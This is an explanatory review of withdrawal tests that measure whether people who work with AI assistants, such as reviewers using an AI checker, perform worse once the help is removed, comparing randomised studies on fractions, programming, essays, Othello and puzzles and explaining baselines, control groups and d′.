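# Withdrawal tests for dependence on AI assistance, and their limits for expert reviewers

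## What a withdrawal test measures

In a withdrawal test, people first work with help, and then researchers take the help away and score their work. Psychologists have used the design since at least the 1960s, with help as simple as another person's hand guiding a joystick, and in the last few years researchers have applied it to AI assistants. They worry that people who use an AI system for long enough will do worse without it than if they had never had it.

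Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written reports after a second AI system, the checker, has flagged passages that are probably wrong. After some months, the reviewer loses the checker's help, perhaps because the contract lapses or the reviewer moves to material the checker cannot handle. Scoring a batch of reviews shows how well the reviewer does now. It is harder to measure how using the checker affected the reviewer, because that requires estimating how well the same person would have done if they had never used it.

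The full design starts with a baseline measurement of each reviewer's unaided accuracy, the share of cases they judge correctly without help, before any exposure to the checker. In the aided phase, reviewers work with the checker, and researchers measure their aided accuracy. Researchers then remove the checker and measure unaided accuracy again on new cases, since reviewers might remember the old verdicts. A never-assisted control group does the same tasks over the same period. Researchers assign reviewers to the two groups at random.

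Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a withdrawal test that took about fifteen minutes in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 667 Americans online, and each solved three easy fraction problems alone. A randomly chosen 349 then did eleven more problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. The sidebar was then removed for the final three problems. The other 318 people did the same eleven problems and the final three without AI. Their sidebar showed worked solutions to the three opening problems and disappeared at the same point, so the sudden change of screen could not explain a difference between the groups.

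The three opening problems gave the experiment a baseline for screening out people who could not do basic fractions. An earlier run had no such baseline, so Liu and colleagues screened people by their scores on the first twelve problems. That screening, together with an attention check, removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because weak solvers with GPT-5 still turned in right answers. The AI group therefore probably kept weak solvers whom the control group lost. When the screening used the baseline, the two groups lost about 12% and 13% of their members.

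### Three subtractions

Suppose a group of reviewers scores 75% at baseline, 90% with an AI checker, and 72% after the checker is removed. A control group that never has the checker also starts at 75% and reaches 78% with practice on the same reports. The first group's shortfall can be expressed as 18 points from its assisted score, 3 points from its baseline, or 6 points from the control group's final score.

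| Comparison with the 72% after removal | Subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aided accuracy | 90 − 72 | 18 points |
| Baseline | 75 − 72 | 3 points |
| Never-assisted control at the same stage | 78 − 72 | 6 points |

Dependence means that earlier help has made unaided performance worse than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how the aided reviewers would have done if they had never used the checker, but the control group is a fair stand-in, so the estimated dependence is 6 points.

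Most of the 18-point fall reflects how good the checker was. Reviewers with no dependence would score 78% after the checker was removed, still 12 points below their aided score. If a better checker raised the group's aided score to 97% and the reviewers' own ability stayed the same, the fall would grow to 25 points, but dependence would still be 6 points.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, uses "tool-removal cost" to mean the difference that having the tool makes to people who have already practised with it, and warns that, despite its name, it measures neither dependence nor lost skill. He illustrates this with a study in which 552 American adults judged health claims. People who saw the AI's verdict first were 88.6% accurate with the AI and 69.2% without it, a gap of 19 points. People who saw the evidence first and had to commit to an answer before seeing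 the verdict were 92.1% accurate with the AI and 64.3% without it, a gap of 28 points. These gaps may have causes other than dependence or lost skill. The verdicts were always correct, so anyone who followed them would score well, and the aided claims always came before the unaided ones, so order effects could also have contributed.

The 3-point fall from baseline understates the checker's effect because it leaves out practice. The control group improved by doing the work, and the aided group made no such gain over the same months. If the aided group had finished at 76%, a before-and-after comparison would have recorded a slight improvement, even though the group would still have been 2 points below the reviewers who never had the checker. A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect. If the last batch of reports was harder and the control group also dropped to 72%, the 3-point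 fall would not be due to the checker.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over four weeks whether news items were real or fake, first alone, then in conversation with a chatbot, then alone again on items they had not seen. The study comes close to the reviewer's situation, but because everyone got the chatbot, it cannot show whether the reported decline in accuracy just after AI use came from the chatbot or from flagging interest in a month-long study.

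The result also depends on what the control group does. Trattner gives a made-up case in which people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after spending the same time on something unrelated. Practising with AI looks like a gain of 10 points over the unrelated activity, but no gain over practising without it. The comparison with unaided practice is the relevant one for a working reviewer, who would have gone on reviewing even without a checker.

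### Over-reliance and deskilling

Over-reliance is accepting the help's output when it is wrong, while the help is still present. To see it, researchers need cases in which the advice is wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, used a creativity task: participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip, with an AI window that offered suggestions, ten of them plausible and ten impossible. The measure of over-reliance was the number of impossible ones that a participant handed in. (Participants knew that they could copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, so the count may pick up some indifference along with misplaced trust.)

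Another method compares people's accuracy with and without assistance on cases the AI gets wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters' odds of labeling such cases correctly were less than half as high when they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments as with no assistance. When raters saw only the AI's overall judgment, their accuracy was also lower than without assistance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong judgments seem to reduce accuracy more when the AI also shows its evidence and reasoning.

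A withdrawal test cannot detect any of this, because it measures performance after the help is removed. The aided phase might have shown it, but in several of these studies the help was almost never wrong. Liu and colleagues gave the assistant the solutions. Rani and colleagues tested their chatbot on 55 news items beforehand and dropped the six it misjudged. The health-claims study used fixed, correct verdicts. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of good help, but it gives participants little or no wrong advice to over-rely on.

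Dependence can still develop under those conditions, and perhaps more easily. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a mechanism. People who have found an assistant to be right every time can sensibly copy its verdicts, and a person who copies a verdict gets no practice at checking. In the model, a person's belief in the assistant's reliability is a weighted average of what they heard about it and what they have seen:

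belief = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement counts for. Suppose a reviewer hears that the checker is right 80% of the time, κ is 10, and the next 30 verdicts all turn out right. The reviewer's belief in the checker's accuracy rises to (8 + 30) / 40, or 95%. As belief rises, the reviewer becomes less likely to examine the evidence, unless the task can't be finished without doing so. Each real check strengthens the reviewer's grasp of the rule it applies, while reading an explanation without having checked adds only a little. A more accurate checker can therefore leave the reviewer less skilled. Trattner has so far supported the model with simulations, which show what its assumptions imply but cannot show that people behave this way.

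Either problem can occur without the other. A reviewer in a hurry may accept the checker's mistakes for a month and still review as well as before once the checker is removed.

Deskilling is the lasting loss of a skill that a person already had, so it is harder to show than dependence. A student who learns less algebra because a chatbot did the exercises is dependent in the sense above, but has not lost any algebra. In the worked example, the aided reviewers ended 6 points behind the control group and 3 points below their own baseline. If the two sets of cases were equally hard, at most 3 of the 6 points can be lost skill, and the rest is improvement they did not make. Even that loss may disappear after a week of working alone. A single test straight after the assistance is removed can estimate dependence at that moment, but establishing deskilling also requires a baseline and later tests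 in which the loss persists.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Percentage correct is a crude score for a reviewer. Someone who rejects every report catches every error, and is useless. So researchers count two things separately. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer marks as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as wrong. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") combines them into a measure of how well the reviewer separates faulty from sound items, whatever their readiness to object:

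d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84.

Suppose a reviewer gets 50 faulty and 50 sound reports at baseline, and rejects 40 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. The hit rate is 0.80, the false-alarm rate is 0.20, and d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. After some months with the checker, the reviewer works alone again, is nervous, and rejects 45 of the 50 faulty reports and 25 of the 50 sound ones. The hit rate has risen to 0.90, but the false-alarm rate has risen to 0.50, so d′ has fallen to 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. A manager who counted only the errors caught would think the reviewer had improved. For the reviewer who rejects everything, both rates are 1.00 and z is infinite, so analysts usually lower both rates slightly, for instance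 to 0.99. The two z terms then cancel and d′ is zero, the same as for guessing.

Accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction when faulty items are rare, as they often are in real work. Suppose that one report in ten is faulty. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% is right 80% of the time. After the checker is removed, the reviewer objects more readily, and the rates rise to 91% and 37%. This barely changes d′, which is now 1.67. Accuracy, however, falls 14 points to about 66% (0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 63), with no loss in the ability to tell good reports from bad. The extra false alarms may well be harmful, but the way to reduce them is to recalibrate how readily the reviewer objects, rather than to retrain the reviewer in finding errors.

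### Where the design comes from

Researchers on learning test people without help because scores during practice are a poor guide to what people retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this. It uses "performance" for temporary fluctuations in what people can do during practice or just after it, and "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later use in new settings. The two can move in opposite directions. In a 1968 experiment described in the review, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them while another person physically guided their movement. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

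Feedback can have the same effect as a guiding hand. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, studied what happens when learners hear their score after every attempt and then have to perform without hearing it. Their explanation, which is directly relevant to reviewers, is that people who always hear how they did may never learn to detect their own errors, and this doesn't harm their performance until the feedback stops. Across the experiments as a whole, less frequent feedback made performance worse during practice but better later. But in the first experiment, in which 48 students practised a timed arm movement, the advantage two days later was too small to distinguish from chance.

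People who build tutoring software face the same problem when they decide how much to tell a student and how much to hold back, a choice the field calls the "assistance dilemma." Some of their studies are effectively withdrawal tests. Marwan, Williams and Price (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints on Performance and Learning*, recruited 250 online workers who were new to programming and gave them two tasks. On the first task, some had no hints, some had hints with a written explanation, and some also had to explain each hint in their own words. Nobody had hints on the second. Both kinds of hint improved work on the first task. On the second, only the people who had explained the hints themselves did better than the group that never had hints, and only on the parts that closely resembled the first task. Those who had only the written explanations did not do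 measurably better or worse than the group without hints.

"Hint withdrawal" does not seem to be an established name for this. Marwan and colleagues write of "a subsequent task without hints". Schmidt and Shapiro write of a "no-KR retention test", where KR is knowledge of results, and use "KR overreliance" for something much nearer to dependence as defined above. *Epistemic Transfer* presents tool withdrawal as an old idea that needs a shared protocol. New labels keep appearing, such as the "dependency-switch test" proposed in *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026). In that test, people do matched tasks with their usual AI, a different AI, or none, which would show which steps of a job currently need a particular system. The test has no group that never used AI, so in the worked example it would yield the 18 points and not the 6.

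## The case that a drop after removal shows dependence

The best evidence that AI help lowers later unaided performance comes from experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then have everyone work without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so if the group that had help does worse at the end, the help is the most likely cause. Researchers have found such gaps among high-school students, adults recruited online and programmers.

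The usual explanation for the drop is missed practice, as in Trattner's model. People who copy an assistant's answers get less practice at working through problems when they're stuck and finding their own mistakes. If this is right, an assistant that gives answers should cause a larger drop than one that only gives hints.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this on nearly a thousand mathematics students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

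The groups differed only in what they could use during the practice period. The control group had the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had much longer hidden instructions. These drew on correct solutions and a list of common mistakes supplied by teachers, and told the chatbot to give hints and never the full solution. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. The school had already placed students in classes at random, except in its honours classes, which the main analysis leaves out.

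| Average score out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes (control) | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, but students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group in the exam. These percentages look large because the control group's scores were low. The 17% gap was 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 10. The GPT Tutor group's 0.4-point shortfall could easily be chance, though a loss of 3 points would also fit the data. Marwan and colleagues' programming hints did no measurable harm either.

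The GPT Tutor group also shows why the fall from aided to unaided accuracy is a poor measure of dependence. These students scored about 33 points lower in the exam than in practice, more than twice the fall in the GPT Base group, but they did as well on the exam as the control group.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It gave hints instead of answers, and it had the right answers to work from. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Perhaps its students did badly in the exam because it had taught them wrong methods, rather than because it gave them answers.

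Bastani and colleagues used the pairing of practice and exam problems to check whether students had learned wrong methods from GPT Base. If they had, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. There was no clear sign of this, although those errors lowered practice scores heavily. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though a student following the working should have caught them more easily. The researchers conclude that students were mostly copying. The students' chat logs fit that conclusion, since the most common message to GPT Base was a plain request for the answer. These students therefore relied too much on the chatbot during practice and did worse when it was removed.

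However, the check's estimates both have wide margins of error. Taken at face value, they mean that the chatbot's mistakes caused about 2 of the 5.4 lost points and something else, such as copying, caused the rest. A chatbot that gave away answers and was always right might have done somewhat less damage.

Losing the laptops is easier to rule out as a cause. The control group never had laptops, while the GPT Base group lost both their laptops and the chatbot just before the exam. But the GPT Tutor group also lost their laptops, and they did about as well as the control group.

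The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Reviewers who feel that a checker has not weakened their own judgment may be just as mistaken.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues found a gap after much less exposure. Their three experiments had 1,222 American participants in total and took about 15 minutes each. The experiment described earlier is the larger of the two on fractions.

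| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved, AI group | Final problems solved, control | Gap in standard deviations (95% interval) | Skipped, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.69) | 20% and 11% |
| 2. Fractions, revised design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 10% and 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) | 8% and 1% |

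The instructions had said that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but it disappeared without warning. Everyone then faced the same three problems and could answer or skip each one. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so nobody lost money by guessing. Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up and score it as a wrong answer. In each experiment, the extra skipping in the AI group is about half the size of the gap in problems solved, so the gap may reflect less effort as well as less ability.

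The test in the fraction experiments was coarse because it had only three problems. They were (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, then (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), then 3/4 ÷ 1/2. The first exactly repeats a practice problem, and the sum inside it, 2/3 + 1/4, appears again in the second. People in the control group had worked on that practice problem by themselves a few minutes earlier and had seen the solution if they got it wrong, while many in the AI group had just asked for the answer. The test is therefore good at detecting missed practice on these particular problems, but it is weaker evidence about how well people understand fractions in general.

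The first experiment has the widest gap but deserves the least weight. It was the only one without a baseline, and it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

By a rough calculation, the exclusion rule could have produced the entire gap in the worst case. If the AI group had lost members at the same rate as the control group, it would have lost more than 40 of the 185 people who stayed in it. Someone who can't solve three of the twelve problems alone probably won't solve many of the last three. If those 40-odd people solved none of the last three, the others must have averaged about 75% for the whole group to average 57%, and the control group averaged 74%.

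The first experiment had a second flaw. Only the AI group saw its screen change before the final problems, and a panel that vanishes halfway through a task might disrupt people's work, whatever it contained.

The second experiment addressed both flaws by adding the baseline and the control group's sidebar. The gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the smaller gap equals one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. Some of the shrinkage may be chance, since the margins of error overlap. The remaining gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019), and it remains among people who got all three opening problems right, where the control group solved 85% of the final problems and the AI group 78%. But the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

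The two groups still received different instructions. Liu and colleagues strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Anyone who already had a pen out would have had an advantage on the final problems, two of which take several steps. The size of that advantage is unknown, but the whole gap between the groups is only six points.

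The third experiment is useful because it tested reading rather than fractions. Participants read two short passages that disagreed, in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and chose how one author would reply to the other. They answered one question alone, five with either GPT-5 or, in the control group, a sidebar of general reading tips, and then three more with neither. The final passages were all on new subjects, so remembering earlier answers didn't help. The AI group still did worse on these, although with 168 people the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

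### Who asks for the answer

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Compared with their own baselines, those who got answers dropped 11 points, while those who asked for hints gained 5.

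This resembles the contrast between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, but it is much weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues' participants chose how to use their assistant, whereas the Turkish students did not choose their chatbot. People who go straight for the answer may be in more of a hurry, or less interested, than people who ask for a hint, so they might have done worse on the final problems even if they had never seen an assistant. The groups had similar scores on the three opening problems, but those problems were too few and too easy to show much about patience.

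The remaining 12% show how much this kind of self-selection can matter. These 37 people said they had not used the AI, and the chat logs mostly confirm this. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, who had no AI. Having an assistant and ignoring it can hardly improve people's skill with fractions, so these people were probably keener or more able from the start. By the same reasoning, the people who asked for answers were probably less so. The AI may still have caused some of their poor performance, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of self-selection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are not necessarily causal.

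The Turkish experiment is therefore the better evidence for the claim that answers do more harm than hints, even though wrong answers complicate its results.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people closer to professional work. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

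The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either gap is much wider than the "17%" in the Turkish study, which was 17% of a low score, or 5.4 points out of 100. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

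Four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone with AI finished. The control group completed less of the work but still knew more about the library. They also ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may be why the gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. That result bears most directly on review work, because finding faults is most of what a reviewer does, but it comes from an exploratory breakdown of a short quiz.

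Unlike a standard withdrawal test, this experiment gave people help with a different task from the quiz, so there is no aided score to compare with the unaided one. It also cannot show deskilling, because nobody knew Trio beforehand.

With 26 people in each group, the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. In a pilot with 20 people, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations, but the control group had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of them finished both tasks. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and the gap was less than half as large. Small pilots often overstate effects, so the hints may not fully explain the smaller gap. Liu and colleagues also found that the effect shrank but did not disappear when they used a better design and a larger sample.

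Unauthorized use of AI by participants could affect any withdrawal test run online. In one earlier pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in a second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools, and accepted answers only as fractions to discourage calculator use. If some people in both groups still used a chatbot on the final problems, the real gap is probably wider than the measured one, because the chatbot would have raised both groups' scores towards full marks.

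Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI group into six subgroups by how they worked. The four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the control group. This pattern fits the missed-practice explanation but adds little independent support for it, because participants chose how they worked, as Liu and colleagues' participants did, and each subgroup had only two to seven members.

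### Learners, short exposure and immediate tests

The three studies are good evidence that AI help can cause dependence, and that a drop after removal sometimes reflects more than the loss of a good tool. In each, people who had AI help ended up performing worse than people who never had it, and this gap also appears in the better-controlled experiments. It is less clear how far this applies to reviewers with years of experience.

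Most of the people in these studies were students or online recruits doing school exercises. Shen and Tamkin tested experienced programmers, but on something new to them. If missed practice causes the drop, their inexperience with the task matters a great deal, because eleven fraction problems may be most of the practice an adult has had since leaving school, while eleven more reports make almost no difference to a reviewer who has checked thousands.

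Reviewers, however, would use a checker for months. The longest exposure in these studies was four class sessions in a semester, and the others lasted well under an hour. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect builds up or wears off with daily use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a general difficulty behind this: controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring a skill, but not at the scale on which people now use AI, and the large-scale usage data that AI companies collect do not record what anyone has learned.

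The tests also came almost immediately. The Turkish students sat each exam in the same session as the practice, the programmers took their quiz straight after the task, and Liu and colleagues' participants went directly to the next problem. Older research on learning suggests that the gap could close or widen over the following weeks. Liu and colleagues cite one randomised trial, by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting decline. They do not know whether the effect in their own experiments lasted even a few hours.

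## The case that unaided performance need not fall

Withdrawal tests often find no loss, and some find a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, collected 13 randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, earlier access to AI raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The collection leaves out Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin, who all found losses, and it mixes ordinary chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so the exact average means little. But the collection suggests that a drop after AI is removed is far from inevitable.

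An assistant can reduce how much people practice, but it can also explain something they would not have understood alone, or take over a chore and leave them more time to study. If those benefits outweigh the missed practice, people should perform better unaided than a control group that never had the assistant.

### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes found such a gain in their own experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic that most knew little about, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and to write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT as well as the web, and about 70% of that group used ChatGPT. The others could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test alone. About a week later they came back and, again alone, took a longer test and wrote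 a second essay, neither of which they had known to expect.

In the October 2026 revision of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3% on the first test. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and its unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better.

The one-week test result is uncertain. In the July version, it was 5.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The same margin around 3.9 points would just include zero. Contractor and Reyes calculate that up to a third of the same-day gain could be due to rule-breaking on the first test, which was more common among students who had used AI.

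Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. The AI group shifted less than two minutes from writing to reading and searching, so the extra reading probably doesn't explain the whole gain. ChatGPT's explanations may have helped too, since the group used it most often to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes warn that the result applies when study time is fixed. People often use AI to finish sooner, and a reviewer who spends half as long on each report because of a checker might learn less from each one.

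Whether the essay gain lasted seems to depend on what students used ChatGPT for. In the July analysis, students who had it write for them handed in essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's, but had no advantage when working alone a week later. Students who used it to explain concepts had almost no advantage on the day and were 0.22 standard deviations ahead a week later, though that lead could be due to chance. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The classification is also unstable, since 32% of AI users counted as purely having the work done for them in July, but only 9%, or about seven people, did in October.

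### No loss straight after removal

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Online participants who were not skilled players finished a game from a set position. A chat assistant that would give the best next move on request was available to 111 of them, and the other 100 played alone. Everyone then played alone from two new positions that called for similar strategy.

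People playing Othello with the assistant finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without it. In the unaided games, the AI group averaged 0.25 discs more, with a 95% interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. The standard deviation of scores was about 3 discs, so a loss of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Bastani and colleagues found losses of about that size, as did Liu and colleagues in their better-controlled fractions experiment. The Othello result is therefore good evidence against a large loss, but it does not rule out a small one.

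Among the 97 people in the AI group who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (ρ = −0.307, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite). The group as a whole did no worse than people who never had the assistant, so this correlation probably doesn't reflect harm. More likely, the aided score partly measured how often people asked for the next move. People who asked more often tended to score higher with the assistant and lower without it. Those who explained their own reasoning to the assistant did better alone, but no better with it. These are associations, because participants chose how to talk to the assistant. Still, they suggest that aided accuracy may be a poor guide to which reviewers would cope without a checker.

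A larger experiment also found no harm, though with a more forgiving test. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose and solve a business problem described in an email from an imaginary boss. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant. The AI group scored higher by 0.17 standard deviations among the less educated and by 0.07 among the more educated, though the second difference could easily be due to chance.

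If the AI group had pasted in the assistant's answer without reading it, they should have known less about the case than people who had worked through it, but on average they did not. However, the questions were about the case they had just finished, and the main one asked for the cause of the problem, which the assistant had often supplied. A reviewer would have a similar advantage if asked what was wrong with a report that the checker had just marked up. Cruces and colleagues therefore write of "carry over" rather than learning. Their test favoured the AI group, much as Liu and colleagues' final fractions favoured the control group.

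### Losses that an average can hide

People who expect AI to cause dependence can reply that an average effect of zero may combine gains for some people with losses for others. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this. In the study, 132 American graduates solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the correct order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help from a simulated AI, then alone again. The AI was always right and never explained anything. For a small deduction from the participant's score, one version revealed the position of one object and the other revealed the positions of three.

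Wu and colleagues scored people on how many objects they placed correctly per minute. In the final unaided phase, people who had been offered the three-object help did about as well as the control group. Those offered the one-object help did somewhat worse (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that the one-object help interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier, but they did not test this.

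Although the three-object group's average was level, the gap between its stronger and weaker halves, as judged by the baseline, was wider at the end than in the control group. The stronger half placed 5.19 objects a minute, compared with 4.82 for the control group's stronger half. The weaker half placed 2.63, compared with 3.36. Each half had only about 20 people, so the wider gap may be chance.

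The difference between heavy and light users was clearer. Wu and colleagues matched each person who had asked for help with someone of similar starting ability who never had. The 24 people who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, against 4.99 for their matches, and took 116 seconds per puzzle against 78. The 36 lighter users did at least as well as their matches. Even with this matching, self-selection could still explain part of the difference.

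To get round this, an overlapping team randomly varied the price of help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved the same kind of puzzle with cheap help, expensive help or none. People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as people with expensive help, although individual use varied so much that even this difference is uncertain. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help and 87 for the expensive-help group. Self-selection cannot easily explain the slower times, because the researchers set the price. A withdrawal test that recorded only unaided accuracy would have missed the difference in speed.

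How often people asked for help did not predict their improvement once the analysis accounted for their starting ability and how long they worked alone before asking, but the time spent working alone did predict it. This fits the missed-practice explanation, though people chose how long to wait, so the time alone may not have caused the improvement.

Losses might also take longer to appear than these experiments lasted. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and compared how their results changed as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% after students started using AI, while scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss in entrance exams appeared only after about two years. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, students who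 used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. But the students chose when to start and how much to use it, and losing interest in school might have led some of them to start using AI or to use it more.

Another reply is that a difference may be real even if it is not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues had about 42 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Their finding of no average loss from the three-object help is compatible with a loss twice as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The same caution applies to a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. Cruces and colleagues' sample was large enough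 to make a loss of more than about 0.1 standard deviations unlikely, but only on questions about a case people had just seen.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say which difference matters.

| Study | What the AI gave | Task | Unaided test | Control group meanwhile | Effect on unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (GPT Base) | Answers on request, often wrong | Topics already taught | Same session | Same problems, with textbook and notes | Loss |
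| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers on request | Familiar fractions; reading | Immediate | Same problems alone | Loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations on request | New programming library | Immediate | Same tasks without AI | Loss |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or text on request | New topic | Same session and a week later | Same essay, with the web | Gain |
| Cruces and colleagues | Diagnosis or draft on request | New case, everyday business problem | Immediate, same case | Same case alone | Small gain or no clear difference |
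| Wu and colleagues (first experiment) | Part of the answer, unexplained | New puzzles | Within minutes | Same kind of puzzle alone | No clear average difference, or a possible loss |
| Li and colleagues | Moves or coaching on request | Game they were not skilled at | Immediate | Same position alone | No clear difference |

Every study tested people in the same session, yet the results went in different directions, so the delay before the test cannot explain the difference. Only Contractor and Reyes also tested people later, and by then the gain in test scores had roughly halved.

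The newness of the task does not explain the different results either. Shen and Tamkin's programmers and the Middlebury students were both learning something unfamiliar, but only the programmers ended up behind. Perhaps a chatbot helps more when the task is mainly to find and understand information, and less when people learn by running into errors and fixing them. That would fit these two studies, but nobody has tested it by varying only the task.

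The difference between answers and explanations has better support, from Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots. But what an assistant could do doesn't fully explain why only some studies found a loss, because people could get answers on request in several of the studies that found none. What they asked for may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group mainly took answers, while the same share of AI users at Middlebury worked with the chatbot without having it do the work for them.

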